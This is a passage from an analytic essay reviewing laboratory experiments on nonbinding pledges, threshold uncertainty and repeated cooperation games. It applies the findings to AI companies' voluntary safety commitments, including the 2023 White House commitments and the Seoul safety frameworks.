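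Blume and Ortmann's groups of nine did well with messages that contained only numbers, but nobody in their game could gain by cheating on an agreement that everyone else kept, and players could send new messages before every round. Public pledges are usually more like announcements than conversations. If they also work like announcements, they will help least with agreements among several rivals that could each gain by cheating.

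## Uncertainty about payoffs and danger thresholds

In most of the experiments so far, everyone knew what each outcome would pay. Parties to real agreements often face three kinds of uncertainty:

- how bad the harm would be if the agreement failed
- where the threshold for harm lies, and so how much they must do to stay on the safe side
- what the other party stands to gain by keeping or breaking its word

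AI companies that promise to hold back a dangerous capability face all three kinds of uncertainty, since even the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks are estimates. In experiments, uncertainty about the threshold has often seriously damaged cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the harm has made little difference.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared the first two kinds of uncertainty. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student received 20 poker chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Students could keep chips or give them to a joint project, and every chip given paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

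Before giving anything, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. The whole group saw these proposals and pledges and knew they were nonbinding. Students played five practice rounds with changing group members, and then each group played once for money.

In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the threshold was the same, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was again €15, but the threshold could be any value from 100 to 200 chips, all equally likely. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerized wheel picked the unknown values after everyone had decided.

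| What was uncertain | Average target proposed for the group | Average pledge per person | Average given per person | People who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

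People who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than people who knew it, but gave only about half as much. Someone who saw only the pledges would not have known that contributions were lower.

Groups that knew the threshold failed only twice, each time because one person gave far less than they had pledged. Of the 20 groups that did not know it, only four gave enough to have any chance of avoiding disaster. The best of these still faced an 80% risk, and all four lost when a wheel was spun to decide the outcome.

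When the threshold was known, most students said afterwards that they had proposed what was best for the group, whereas when it was unknown, most said they had wanted to propose something realistic or to get others to give more. Yet most students in every version said they did not feel betrayed, perhaps because few had taken the pledges at face value.

### Why a known threshold makes pledges worth keeping

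Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and each member pledges 15 chips.

1. If all ten keep their pledges, each gives up chips worth €6, keeps chips worth €5 and receives €7.50 from the project. Each ends up with €12.50.
2. If one member gives 14 instead, that member saves €1, but the group is one chip short and everyone loses €15.
3. A member who is going to cause the disaster anyway does best by giving nothing. That member keeps €11, receives €6.75 from the others' chips and loses €15, which leaves €2.75. Cheating therefore costs €9.75.
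4. If nobody else gives anything, one person cannot reach 150 alone, so the best reply is to give nothing too.

The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one, like a stag hunt. A pledge of 15 chips is self-committing, because a member who expects the others to give their share wants to do the same. It isn't quite self-signalling, since someone who planned to give nothing would still earn a little from other people's chips.

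Uncertainty about the loss doesn't change this. Even if everyone knew the loss would be €10, the lowest possible amount, the cheat would end up with €7.75 instead of €12.50.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

1. The group does best by giving all 200 chips, which removes the risk. Each member then ends up with €10. If nobody gives anything, each is €4 out of pocket.
2. If one member holds back a single €1 chip, the chance of disaster rises by about one percentage point. That costs the member 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have returned. The member gains 80 cents overall.
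3. The same is true of every €1 chip, so selfish members hold them all back. The group's total falls to 100.
4. At 100 chips, disaster is all but certain, and holding back a cheap chip makes it no more likely. Each cheap chip costs its owner 10 cents and returns only 5, so selfish members hold these back too.

When the threshold is uncertain, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give anything, so the game becomes a ten-person prisoner's dilemma. Each chip lowers the odds of disaster only slightly, and most of the benefit goes to other people, whereas one missing chip can cause the disaster when the threshold is known.

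The students gave more than this theory predicts, as people usually do in public goods games. Many gave exactly ten chips, the number of cheap ones.

### How narrow the range has to be

The same reasoning gives a dividing line. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, holding back one chip raises the average loss by €15/*R*. Giving a €1 chip is therefore worthwhile only if

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1

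which means that *R* can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by adding three narrower ranges to the known threshold and the wide range from their first experiment. Each row below covers ten groups of ten.

| Possible thresholds | Value of a €1 chip to its giver | Average pledge | Average given | People who gave at least what they pledged | Result |
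|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 groups avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 groups removed all risk, and 6 had a 30–80% chance of avoiding disaster |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | No group had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | No group had any chance |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 1 group had a 7% chance |

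Widening the range from 145–155 chips to 140–160 left the average pledge unchanged but cut the average contribution by about a quarter. No group facing the wider range reached 140 chips, though one fell only one chip short.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that better forecasts of a climate tipping point would change countries' behavior only if they brought the uncertainty below the dividing line. Where forecasts could not do this, they recommended enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

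The formula also implies that when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each member's loss would have to be at least €95, instead of €15, to make giving worthwhile. A severe enough harm could therefore make up for a vague threshold, but a selfish party would count only the harm that falls on itself. Neither experiment tested this by raising the loss.

### Unequal wealth and announced intentions

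Even when everyone knows the threshold, they may disagree about who should pay. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied this in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), with 240 students in groups of six. Each student started with €40, and the group had to put €120 into a fund over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left.

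A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 from each member in each round. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three members and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" members had €28 left and the "rich" members had €40. After that, each member could give €0, €2 or €4 a round. In some groups, members could also announce how much they planned to give, after rounds 3 and 7.

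| | Groups that reached the target without announcements | Groups that reached it with announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If the group split the remaining payments equally, at €2 each a round, a poor member would keep €14 for certain. If nobody gave anything, that member would have an even chance of keeping €28, which is also worth €14 on average. A rich member would keep €26 under an equal split, compared with an average of €20 if nobody gave. The poor therefore had reason to join in only if the rich paid more than an equal share.

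In successful groups, rich members gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they had a choice, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor members of successful groups had each given about €20 in total. In failing groups, the rich had given about €13 and the poor about €18. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a group whose rich members give more is closer to its target. But Tavoni and colleagues also thought that early giving showed the poor that the rich were willing to share the burden.

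People largely kept their word. After the second announcement, unequal groups planned to give an average of €32.60 over the last three rounds and gave €31.80. The evidence that announcements caused the higher success rate is weaker, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Even the rise from two successes to six was marginally significant (p = 0.085 in a one-sided test).

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which groups facing a collective risk did better when members could share how they felt and what they expected, even when the members came from different cultures. Talking helped cooperative members keep giving after their group had fallen behind, but it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

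### Do the threshold results hold up?

All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could send messages, so their experiments cannot show how much the pledges helped. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports a similar experiment in Vienna that included a round without messages. With a known threshold of 150 chips, three in ten groups reached it without messages and six in ten did with them. With a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, messages raised the average chance of success from 37% to 50%.

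The 50% is far above the Magdeburg result, where most groups facing the same range had no chance. In Vienna, uncertainty about the group's total did not significantly reduce contributions, and people mostly kept their pledges. The researchers suggested that Magdeburg's practice rounds might have taught students how others behaved. However, Barrett and Dannenberg had found no significant correlation between what people gave in the practice rounds and what they gave in the real game.

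The price of a chip may explain more of the gap. Vienna's expensive chips cost €0.50 instead of €1, so under the widest range a selfish player gained 30 cents by holding one back, instead of 80. The lower price also moves the dividing line from 15.8 chips to about 33. A range of 140 to 160, which is 20 chips wide, therefore falls on the good side of the line in Vienna and on the bad side in Magdeburg. Groups facing that range had an average 74% chance of success in Vienna and none in Magdeburg, as the theory predicts. Only the result for the widest range conflicts with the theory, and players in Vienna had less to gain by holding chips back.

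The Vienna researchers also ran a weakest-link version, in which every member had to reach the threshold. Nine groups in ten succeeded when each member knew they had to give 15 chips. When members knew only that the requirement was between 10 and 20 chips, the average chance of success fell to 15%, even with messages. In theory, this version remains a coordination game under uncertainty, because each member's choice can still decide the result. But a few people gave little, and nobody else could make up for them.

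Another objection is that people don't know the exact odds of where a real threshold lies. Dannenberg et al. (2015) tested this with groups that played over several rounds. Groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. They did worse when they knew only the odds of each possible value, and worse still when they didn't know even the odds. Early, credible commitments helped groups cope with the uncertainty.

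Barrett and Dannenberg also kept the range fixed, although people may learn more as they approach a danger. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave some groups a warning halfway through a ten-round game. Groups of six had to put enough money into a fund to reach a threshold or lose 90% of what they had left. They made pledges before rounds 1 and 6. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 gave an average of $119, while groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 gave an average of $101.

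Before round 6, some of the uncertain groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156. They gave $109, not reliably more than groups without a warning. Others learned a narrower range, $108 to $132, which increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, but again not reliably. So late information can help, but only if it is precise, and it may not be enough for a group that has already given too little.

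In this game, groups kept cooperating under uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group would do best by contributing about $107 in total, because complete safety would have cost all its members' money. Selfish players would have given only about $11. The groups gave close to the best amount and still faced a 58% chance of disaster on average. A high risk of disaster therefore doesn't always mean that pledges were broken, since safety can cost more than it is worth even to a group that cooperates fully.

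In their review of earlier work, Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the harm has no threshold.

The stakes in all these experiments were small. Multiplying every cost and loss by a million would not move the dividing line, but it might change how people behave near it. The thresholds were also artificial, since crossing them caused a single loss on a set date. Tavoni and colleagues cautioned that gradual damage might give people useful warnings but also make free riding worse.

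Outside the laboratory, the parties may also influence how uncertain the threshold is. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical paper that lists the spread of AI as one such dilemma, models players who can pay to learn the threshold before deciding what to do. It also notes that people can deliberately create uncertainty by spreading misinformation. The model leaves out communication, so it cannot show whether players who paid to learn the threshold would share it honestly.

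### When only one side knows the game

A party may also be unsure whether the other side would gain by cheating. In McDaniel (2011), *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, two players each chose whether to enter a market or cooperate by staying out. One player knew whether the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The other knew only that one of the two games had a 70% chance of being the one they were playing. In some sessions, the informed player could send a message stating an intended move, "in" or "out", but not which game they were playing.

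There were two versions, each with the same prisoner's dilemma but a different stag hunt:

| Payoff to a player who | Prisoner's dilemma | Riskier stag hunt | Safer stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out when the other stays out | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enters when the other enters | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enters alone | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Stays out alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critical belief is 67% in the riskier stag hunt and 40% in the safer one. In the riskier game, a player who plans to enter gains by persuading the other to stay out, but in the safer game such a player would lose by doing so. The next table shows the share of rounds in which both players stayed out.

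| Version | Game the uninformed player thought more likely | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | 25% | 16% |
| Riskier stag hunt | Stag hunt | 42% | 32% |
| Safer stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | 6% | 68% |
| Safer stag hunt | Stag hunt | 35% | 85% |

Messages greatly increased cooperation in the version with the safer stag hunt but did not help in the other. As McDaniel acknowledged, the two stag hunts differ in both risk and the motive to lie, so this result cannot show which matters more.

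The success in the safer version is surprising because the messages revealed little about the game. Informed players said "out" in 87% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and 91% of stag hunt rounds. But they kept their word more often than selfish players would, staying out in 67% of prisoner's dilemmas when they could send messages, compared with 12% when they could not. Both players earned more as a result, so informed players seem to have used messages mainly to cooperate, not to exploit what they knew.

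Partners stayed together for all 16 rounds, however, and swapped roles every four. Uninformed players were more likely to cooperate after an "out" message if the informed player had told the truth in the previous round. Strangers who met only once might have behaved differently.

### Private costs and richer messages

Parties may also know which game they are in but not how much the others would give up by cooperating. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, studied groups of three in which each person privately knew how much they had to contribute. If two of the three contributed, all three received a benefit. In some sessions, everyone could first send one of two messages.

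A group like this does best when exactly two members contribute, ideally the two who would give up the least. A third contribution is wasted, and so is a single one. But each member would rather have the other two contribute, so each has a reason to exaggerate how much they would give up. In the experiment, people responded strongly to the messages they received but were less systematic in the messages they sent, and the results were mixed.

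Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, later tested three kinds of communication. Two of three people again had to contribute, and each privately knew their own cost. Some groups exchanged two-option messages, others chose from a longer list of numbers, and others chatted freely by text. The 2015 working paper reports that only free chat produced a significant gain, and that it reached the theoretical limit for selfish players with private costs.

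A longer list of allowed messages lets people report their costs more precisely but gives them no better reason to be honest. Free chat also lets them work out an agreement, as it does in other public goods games, though this is easier for three people than for a larger group.

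## Repeated dealings and seeing whether promises are kept

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who will never meet a partner again gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. If the two are likely to meet again, a player who breaks a promise may lose the partner's cooperation in every later round. Whether the threat of that loss is enough to make the player keep the promise depends on how likely another meeting is, and on how soon and how clearly each player sees what the other did.

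### How repetition changes the game

Suppose that in each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Economists label these payoffs *T* = 5 (the temptation to cheat), *R* = 3 (the reward for joint cooperation), *P* = 1 (the punishment when both defect) and *S* = 0 (the "sucker's payoff"). After each round, the same two players play another with probability δ.

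To keep things simple, consider only two strategies. One is to defect in every round. The other, called "Grim", is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect forever. If δ is 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, and the players can expect these totals:

| | Player 2 uses Grim | Player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses Grim** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Player 1 always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

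Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the match as a whole is now a stag hunt. Cooperating with a Grim partner earns 12 and defecting earns 8, but defecting is better against a partner who always defects.

For other values of δ, two Grim players each earn *R*/(1 − δ) on average. A player who cheats a Grim partner gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

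δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 0.5

Against Grim, which defects forever once the other player cheats, cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round. A player therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if they can expect at least one more round on average, which means the chance of another round is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because no strategy punishes cheating more heavily than Grim does.

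That calculation assumes that the partner is certain to use Grim. If the partner is equally likely to use either strategy, Grim is the better choice only if

*R*/(1 − δ) + *S* ≥ *T* + *P*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*) = 3/5 = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium but not a risk-dominant one.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Critical belief |
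|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

The critical belief falls quickly because a Grim player who meets a cheat loses only 1 point, in the first round, and then stops cooperating, while the benefit of finding a cooperative partner grows with the length of the match.

Repetition makes a promise to cooperate self-committing but not self-signalling, as with Farrell and Rabin's competing firms. A player who plans to defect throughout still gains from being believed. When δ is 0.75, that player gets 8 points against a partner who believes the promise and uses Grim, but only 4 against one who defects from the start.

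The argument also holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Which threshold predicts behavior

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers to test whether people respond to these thresholds. The data cover 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Partners saw each other's choices after every round, and each person played several matches with different partners. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match.

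| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both thresholds matter, but passing only the lower one does little to increase cooperation. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the evidence contradicts an assumption economists often make when studying price-fixing, that firms will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it.

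Passing the higher threshold isn't always enough either. In two games where δ was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant, 86% of people cooperated by the seventh match in one and only about a third in the other. The critical beliefs, calculated from the payoffs, were about 5% and 35% respectively, so cooperation was high only where people needed very little trust to try it. With the payoffs above, a δ of 0.6 would therefore be a poor basis for optimism, much weaker than 0.9.

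People also had to learn how much the future mattered. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation by 14 percentage points in people's first match and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Parties in a single long relationship, with no earlier ones to learn from, may respond more like people in their first match.

Early luck can also have lasting effects. People whose previous partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. If beliefs start close to the critical level, a few good or bad encounters could push a group toward very different habits.

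### Words compared with deeds

People can also learn about a partner from how that partner treated someone else. Besides their sessions with messages, Duffy and Feltovich ran sessions in which one member of each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner. People played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a version of Chicken.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
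|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with no information | 22% | 61% | 54% |
| Cooperation with messages | 40% | 84% | 56% |
| Cooperation with sight of the last action | 40% | 76% | 63% |
| Messages that were true | 63% | 89% | 54% |
| Last actions that matched the next one | 72% | 80% | 67% |

Messages predicted behavior better than past actions did in the stag hunt, where the sender had no reason to lie, but worse in the other two games. Average payoffs were also higher with messages in the stag hunt and with information about past actions in the other two games. However, none of these payoff differences was statistically significant, and the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were almost equal.

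In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 60% of the time with someone who had cooperated in the previous round and 21% of the time with someone who had defected, even though they would have earned more by defecting in both cases. So even among strangers, people with a bad record received less cooperation, because others were willing to give up money to treat cooperators well.

In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) then showed receivers both the sender's current message and the sender's last action. In half of the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's last message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied to the previous partner.

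Seeing both a partner's message and their last action did not produce more cooperation than seeing either one. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 35% of the time when they saw both, and 39% when they could also detect lies. Results differed greatly depending on whether the message and the action agreed. When they agreed, results in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt were at least as good as when people saw only one, but when they conflicted, results were about as poor as when people saw neither.

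Senders in the prisoner's dilemma who broke one promise usually broke the next. Among those who promised to cooperate in two successive rounds, senders who kept the first promise kept the second 85% of the time, while those who broke the first kept the second only 8% of the time. Receivers did not make full use of this information, cooperating with 43% of the promise-keepers and 17% of the promise-breakers. Once receivers knew the sender's last action and current message, the earlier message had no significant effect on whether they cooperated.

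Senders may have responded more to being watched. When partners could detect lies, the share of true messages in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 56% to 64%. In the final round, when no later partner would see the result, senders who had kept their last promise to cooperate kept the new one only 70% of the time. Evidently, some of their earlier honesty was meant to build their reputation.

Letting people see what others have done does not increase cooperation in every game. Duffy and Feltovich note that in Wilson and Sell's public goods experiment, showing people one another's past contributions lowered contributions when nobody could make announcements. People who see others giving little may decide to give little themselves. When people could both see past contributions and make announcements, contributions returned to about the level of groups that could do neither.

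Observation may also matter because it lets trust recover. Charness and Grosskopf (2004), in *What makes cheap talk effective?*, used a stag hunt in which playing safe always paid the same amount, so a player who played safe could not tell from the payoff whether the partner had cooperated. They varied whether players could send messages and whether players learned what their partner had done.

According to the 2001 working paper *Cheap Talk, Information, and Coordination*, messages raised coordination a great deal whether or not players learned their partner's choice, and seemed to raise it more when they did. Without messages, learning the partner's choice was not enough to overcome players' pessimism. One likely reason messages and this information work well together is that a cautious player who sees a promise kept has grounds to trust the next one.

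### Cheating that comes to light late

In the repeated game above, a victim learns of a defection immediately and can respond in the next round. Suppose a cheat can defect for *k* rounds before the partner finds out. The cheat earns 5 points in each of those rounds, and a Grim player who meets a constant defector loses a point in each of them. The same calculations give δ^*k* ≥ 0.5 for cooperation to be an equilibrium and δ^*k* ≥ 0.6 for it to be risk-dominant.

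| Rounds of cheating before the partner finds out | Lowest δ for an equilibrium | Lowest δ for risk dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Two parties with a 75% chance of meeting again can comfortably sustain cooperation if they detect cheating immediately, but not if detection takes three rounds. Faster detection can therefore substitute for a longer relationship.

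### Cheating that looks like an accident

A party can often see a bad result but not whether the other side meant it. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on this problem, in which 312 people at the University of Nottingham played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a δ of 7/8. In every round, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each player's choice, and partners saw only the result. Even if both players meant to cooperate, at least one would appear to defect in 23% of rounds, so two Grim players would stop cooperating after about four rounds on average.

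In some sessions, players also had to send their partner a message stating what they had chosen, and the partner saw the message together with the result. A player whose choice the computer had reversed could therefore explain the accident, but a player who had cheated could give the same explanation.

Cooperating gave the partner either 2 or 1.5 times as much as it cost the player. With the higher return, simple strategies such as Grim could sustain cooperation despite the errors, but cooperating was not risk-dominant. With the lower return, these strategies could not sustain cooperation, although they could have if players had seen each other's intentions.

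| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Higher return: meant to cooperate in first round | 47% | 60% |
| Higher return: meant to cooperate, all rounds | 33% | 44% |
| Lower return: meant to cooperate in first round | 39% | 28% |
| Lower return: meant to cooperate, all rounds | 25% | 21% |

Messages helped players cooperate when cooperation was already in their interest. When it was not, messages seem to have reduced cooperation, though the drop was only marginally significant in the first round (p = 0.063) and not significant over all rounds. Arechar and colleagues suggest that promises nobody has reason to believe may make people more suspicious of one another.

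Most messages were true (78% with the higher return and 68% with the lower). But when a player appeared to defect and claimed to have meant to cooperate, the claim was true only 24% of the time with the higher return and 8% with the lower.

Partners judged these excuses partly by the player's record. With the higher return, they forgave an excuse 52% of the time if the player had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16% of the time if the player had made the same excuse in that round. They also gave some weight to the excuse itself, since they cooperated only 29% of the time when a player cooperated, then defected and admitted it.

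Proof of intentions supports cooperation better than a claim about them. In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), players in a game with similar errors could see exactly what their partners had intended, and cooperation rose. An outside inspector might give organizations similar evidence of each other's intentions, and so might the embedded evaluators that some proposals for AI companies include.

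In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) compared talk before a repeated game with talk that continued during it. Talking beforehand led to very high cooperation at the start. Cooperation stayed high without further talk if players could see each other's actions perfectly, but if they could see them only imperfectly, they needed to keep talking to maintain it.

A single conversation can therefore establish trust but can't settle later arguments about what happened. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reused the human results from that experiment and had other people play against an AI system. Repeated talk substantially increased cooperation between humans but had no detectable effect on cooperation with the AI, so the benefit may depend on who is talking.

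### How far observation can replace enforcement

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate pledges and then report on their progress, a system called "pledge and review". Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Reviewing people's pledges led groups to set higher targets and members to pledge more, but had little effect on how much they contributed.

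The result fits the theory of repeated games. A review changes what a selfish party does only if someone will respond to a bad report in a way that hurts the party more than it gained by breaking its word. Disapproval alone may not hurt enough, but it may still make people want to sound ambitious, since making a generous pledge requires no sacrifice at the time.

Another option is to make the statements themselves partly binding. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested this in a weakest-link game. Before the game, players could announce an effort level and revise it when chances arose, but they had to play the last level they had set. Because another chance to revise might not come, any announcement could become final. Groups earned more this way than with several forms of nonbinding messages, including messages they could revise. However,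 nobody in a weakest-link game gains by breaking an agreement that everyone else keeps, so the experiment shows that partial commitment can reassure people but doesn't show that it can restrain someone who wants to cheat.

Two parties can rely on watching each other instead of on formal penalties when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, can detect a breach quickly, and can each withdraw something the other values. Price-fixing firms often meet all three conditions. The conditions don't all hold when one party can gain a permanent lead by cheating once, because its rivals may have nothing it values left to withdraw by the time they find out.

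Groups also have trouble punishing only the cheat, even when they can see exactly who it was. If the members of a fishery respond to one cheat by overfishing, they also punish everyone who kept the agreement. A fine falls only on the cheat, which may be partly why Ostrom's groups did best when they combined discussion with penalties they had voted for.

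## Pledges to test, report and submit to audits

Rivals can hold each other to an agreement only if they find out quickly when someone breaks it. This is hard with AI companies because they do much of their safety work in private. Outsiders often can't tell what a company's tests found, how well it guards its models or how much computing power its safety staff get unless the company tells them. Since 2023, leading companies have repeatedly promised to test their models, report the results and let outsiders check their work. Keeping these promises would make the companies' other promises easier to verify, but someone also has to check that these are kept.

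### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do something dangerous
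2. share information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, their limits and their safety tests
7. do research on risks to society
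8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges

The July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Neither included penalties or a way to monitor the companies.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether there is evidence that the 16 companies kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

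The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

Apple had less time than the others, but the first two groups both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better fit what the first group was already doing. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, separated high and low scorers even more clearly. Its six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

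Scores also varied widely between commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images, though many companies got full marks only because they made no models that generate either. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.

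### When a company discloses nothing

The main objection to these scores is that they count missing disclosure as a breach, though only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its weights perfectly and still scored zero because it didn't disclose how. It might have had a good reason not to, since details of its security could help a thief.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this but reply that the companies made the commitments publicly and say they support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. And since at least one company had met each indicator for protecting weights, they argue that others could disclose more without risking their security.

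I don't want to overstate this reply.

It justifies grading companies on openness, but the grades are not a compliance rate. The 17% score for protecting weights is especially hard to interpret. Companies have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing an unreleased model, so the low score probably reflects secrecy more than neglect. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect.

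In an earlier check, a year after the first signing, *MIT Technology Review* avoided part of the problem by asking the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, third-party reporting and public reporting. The two checks broadly agree, though the magazine relied on what companies chose to say about themselves.

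The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave a point for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. A company that would have published its safety tests anyway gets the same point as one that published them because it had promised to. The laboratory experiments could separate these cases by comparing people who could make promises with people who could not, but there is no similar group of AI companies that could not make promises.

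### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if it could not reduce them enough, including holding back the model. Unlike most of the 2023 commitments, this promise had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published its framework.

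Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the summit, and other companies followed, bringing the total to twelve. Researchers scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54%.

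Those scores measure what companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. AI risk management is also a young field, so low marks against the standards of older industries are not surprising. The vague wording matters more, because often no one can tell whether a company has kept a vague promise.

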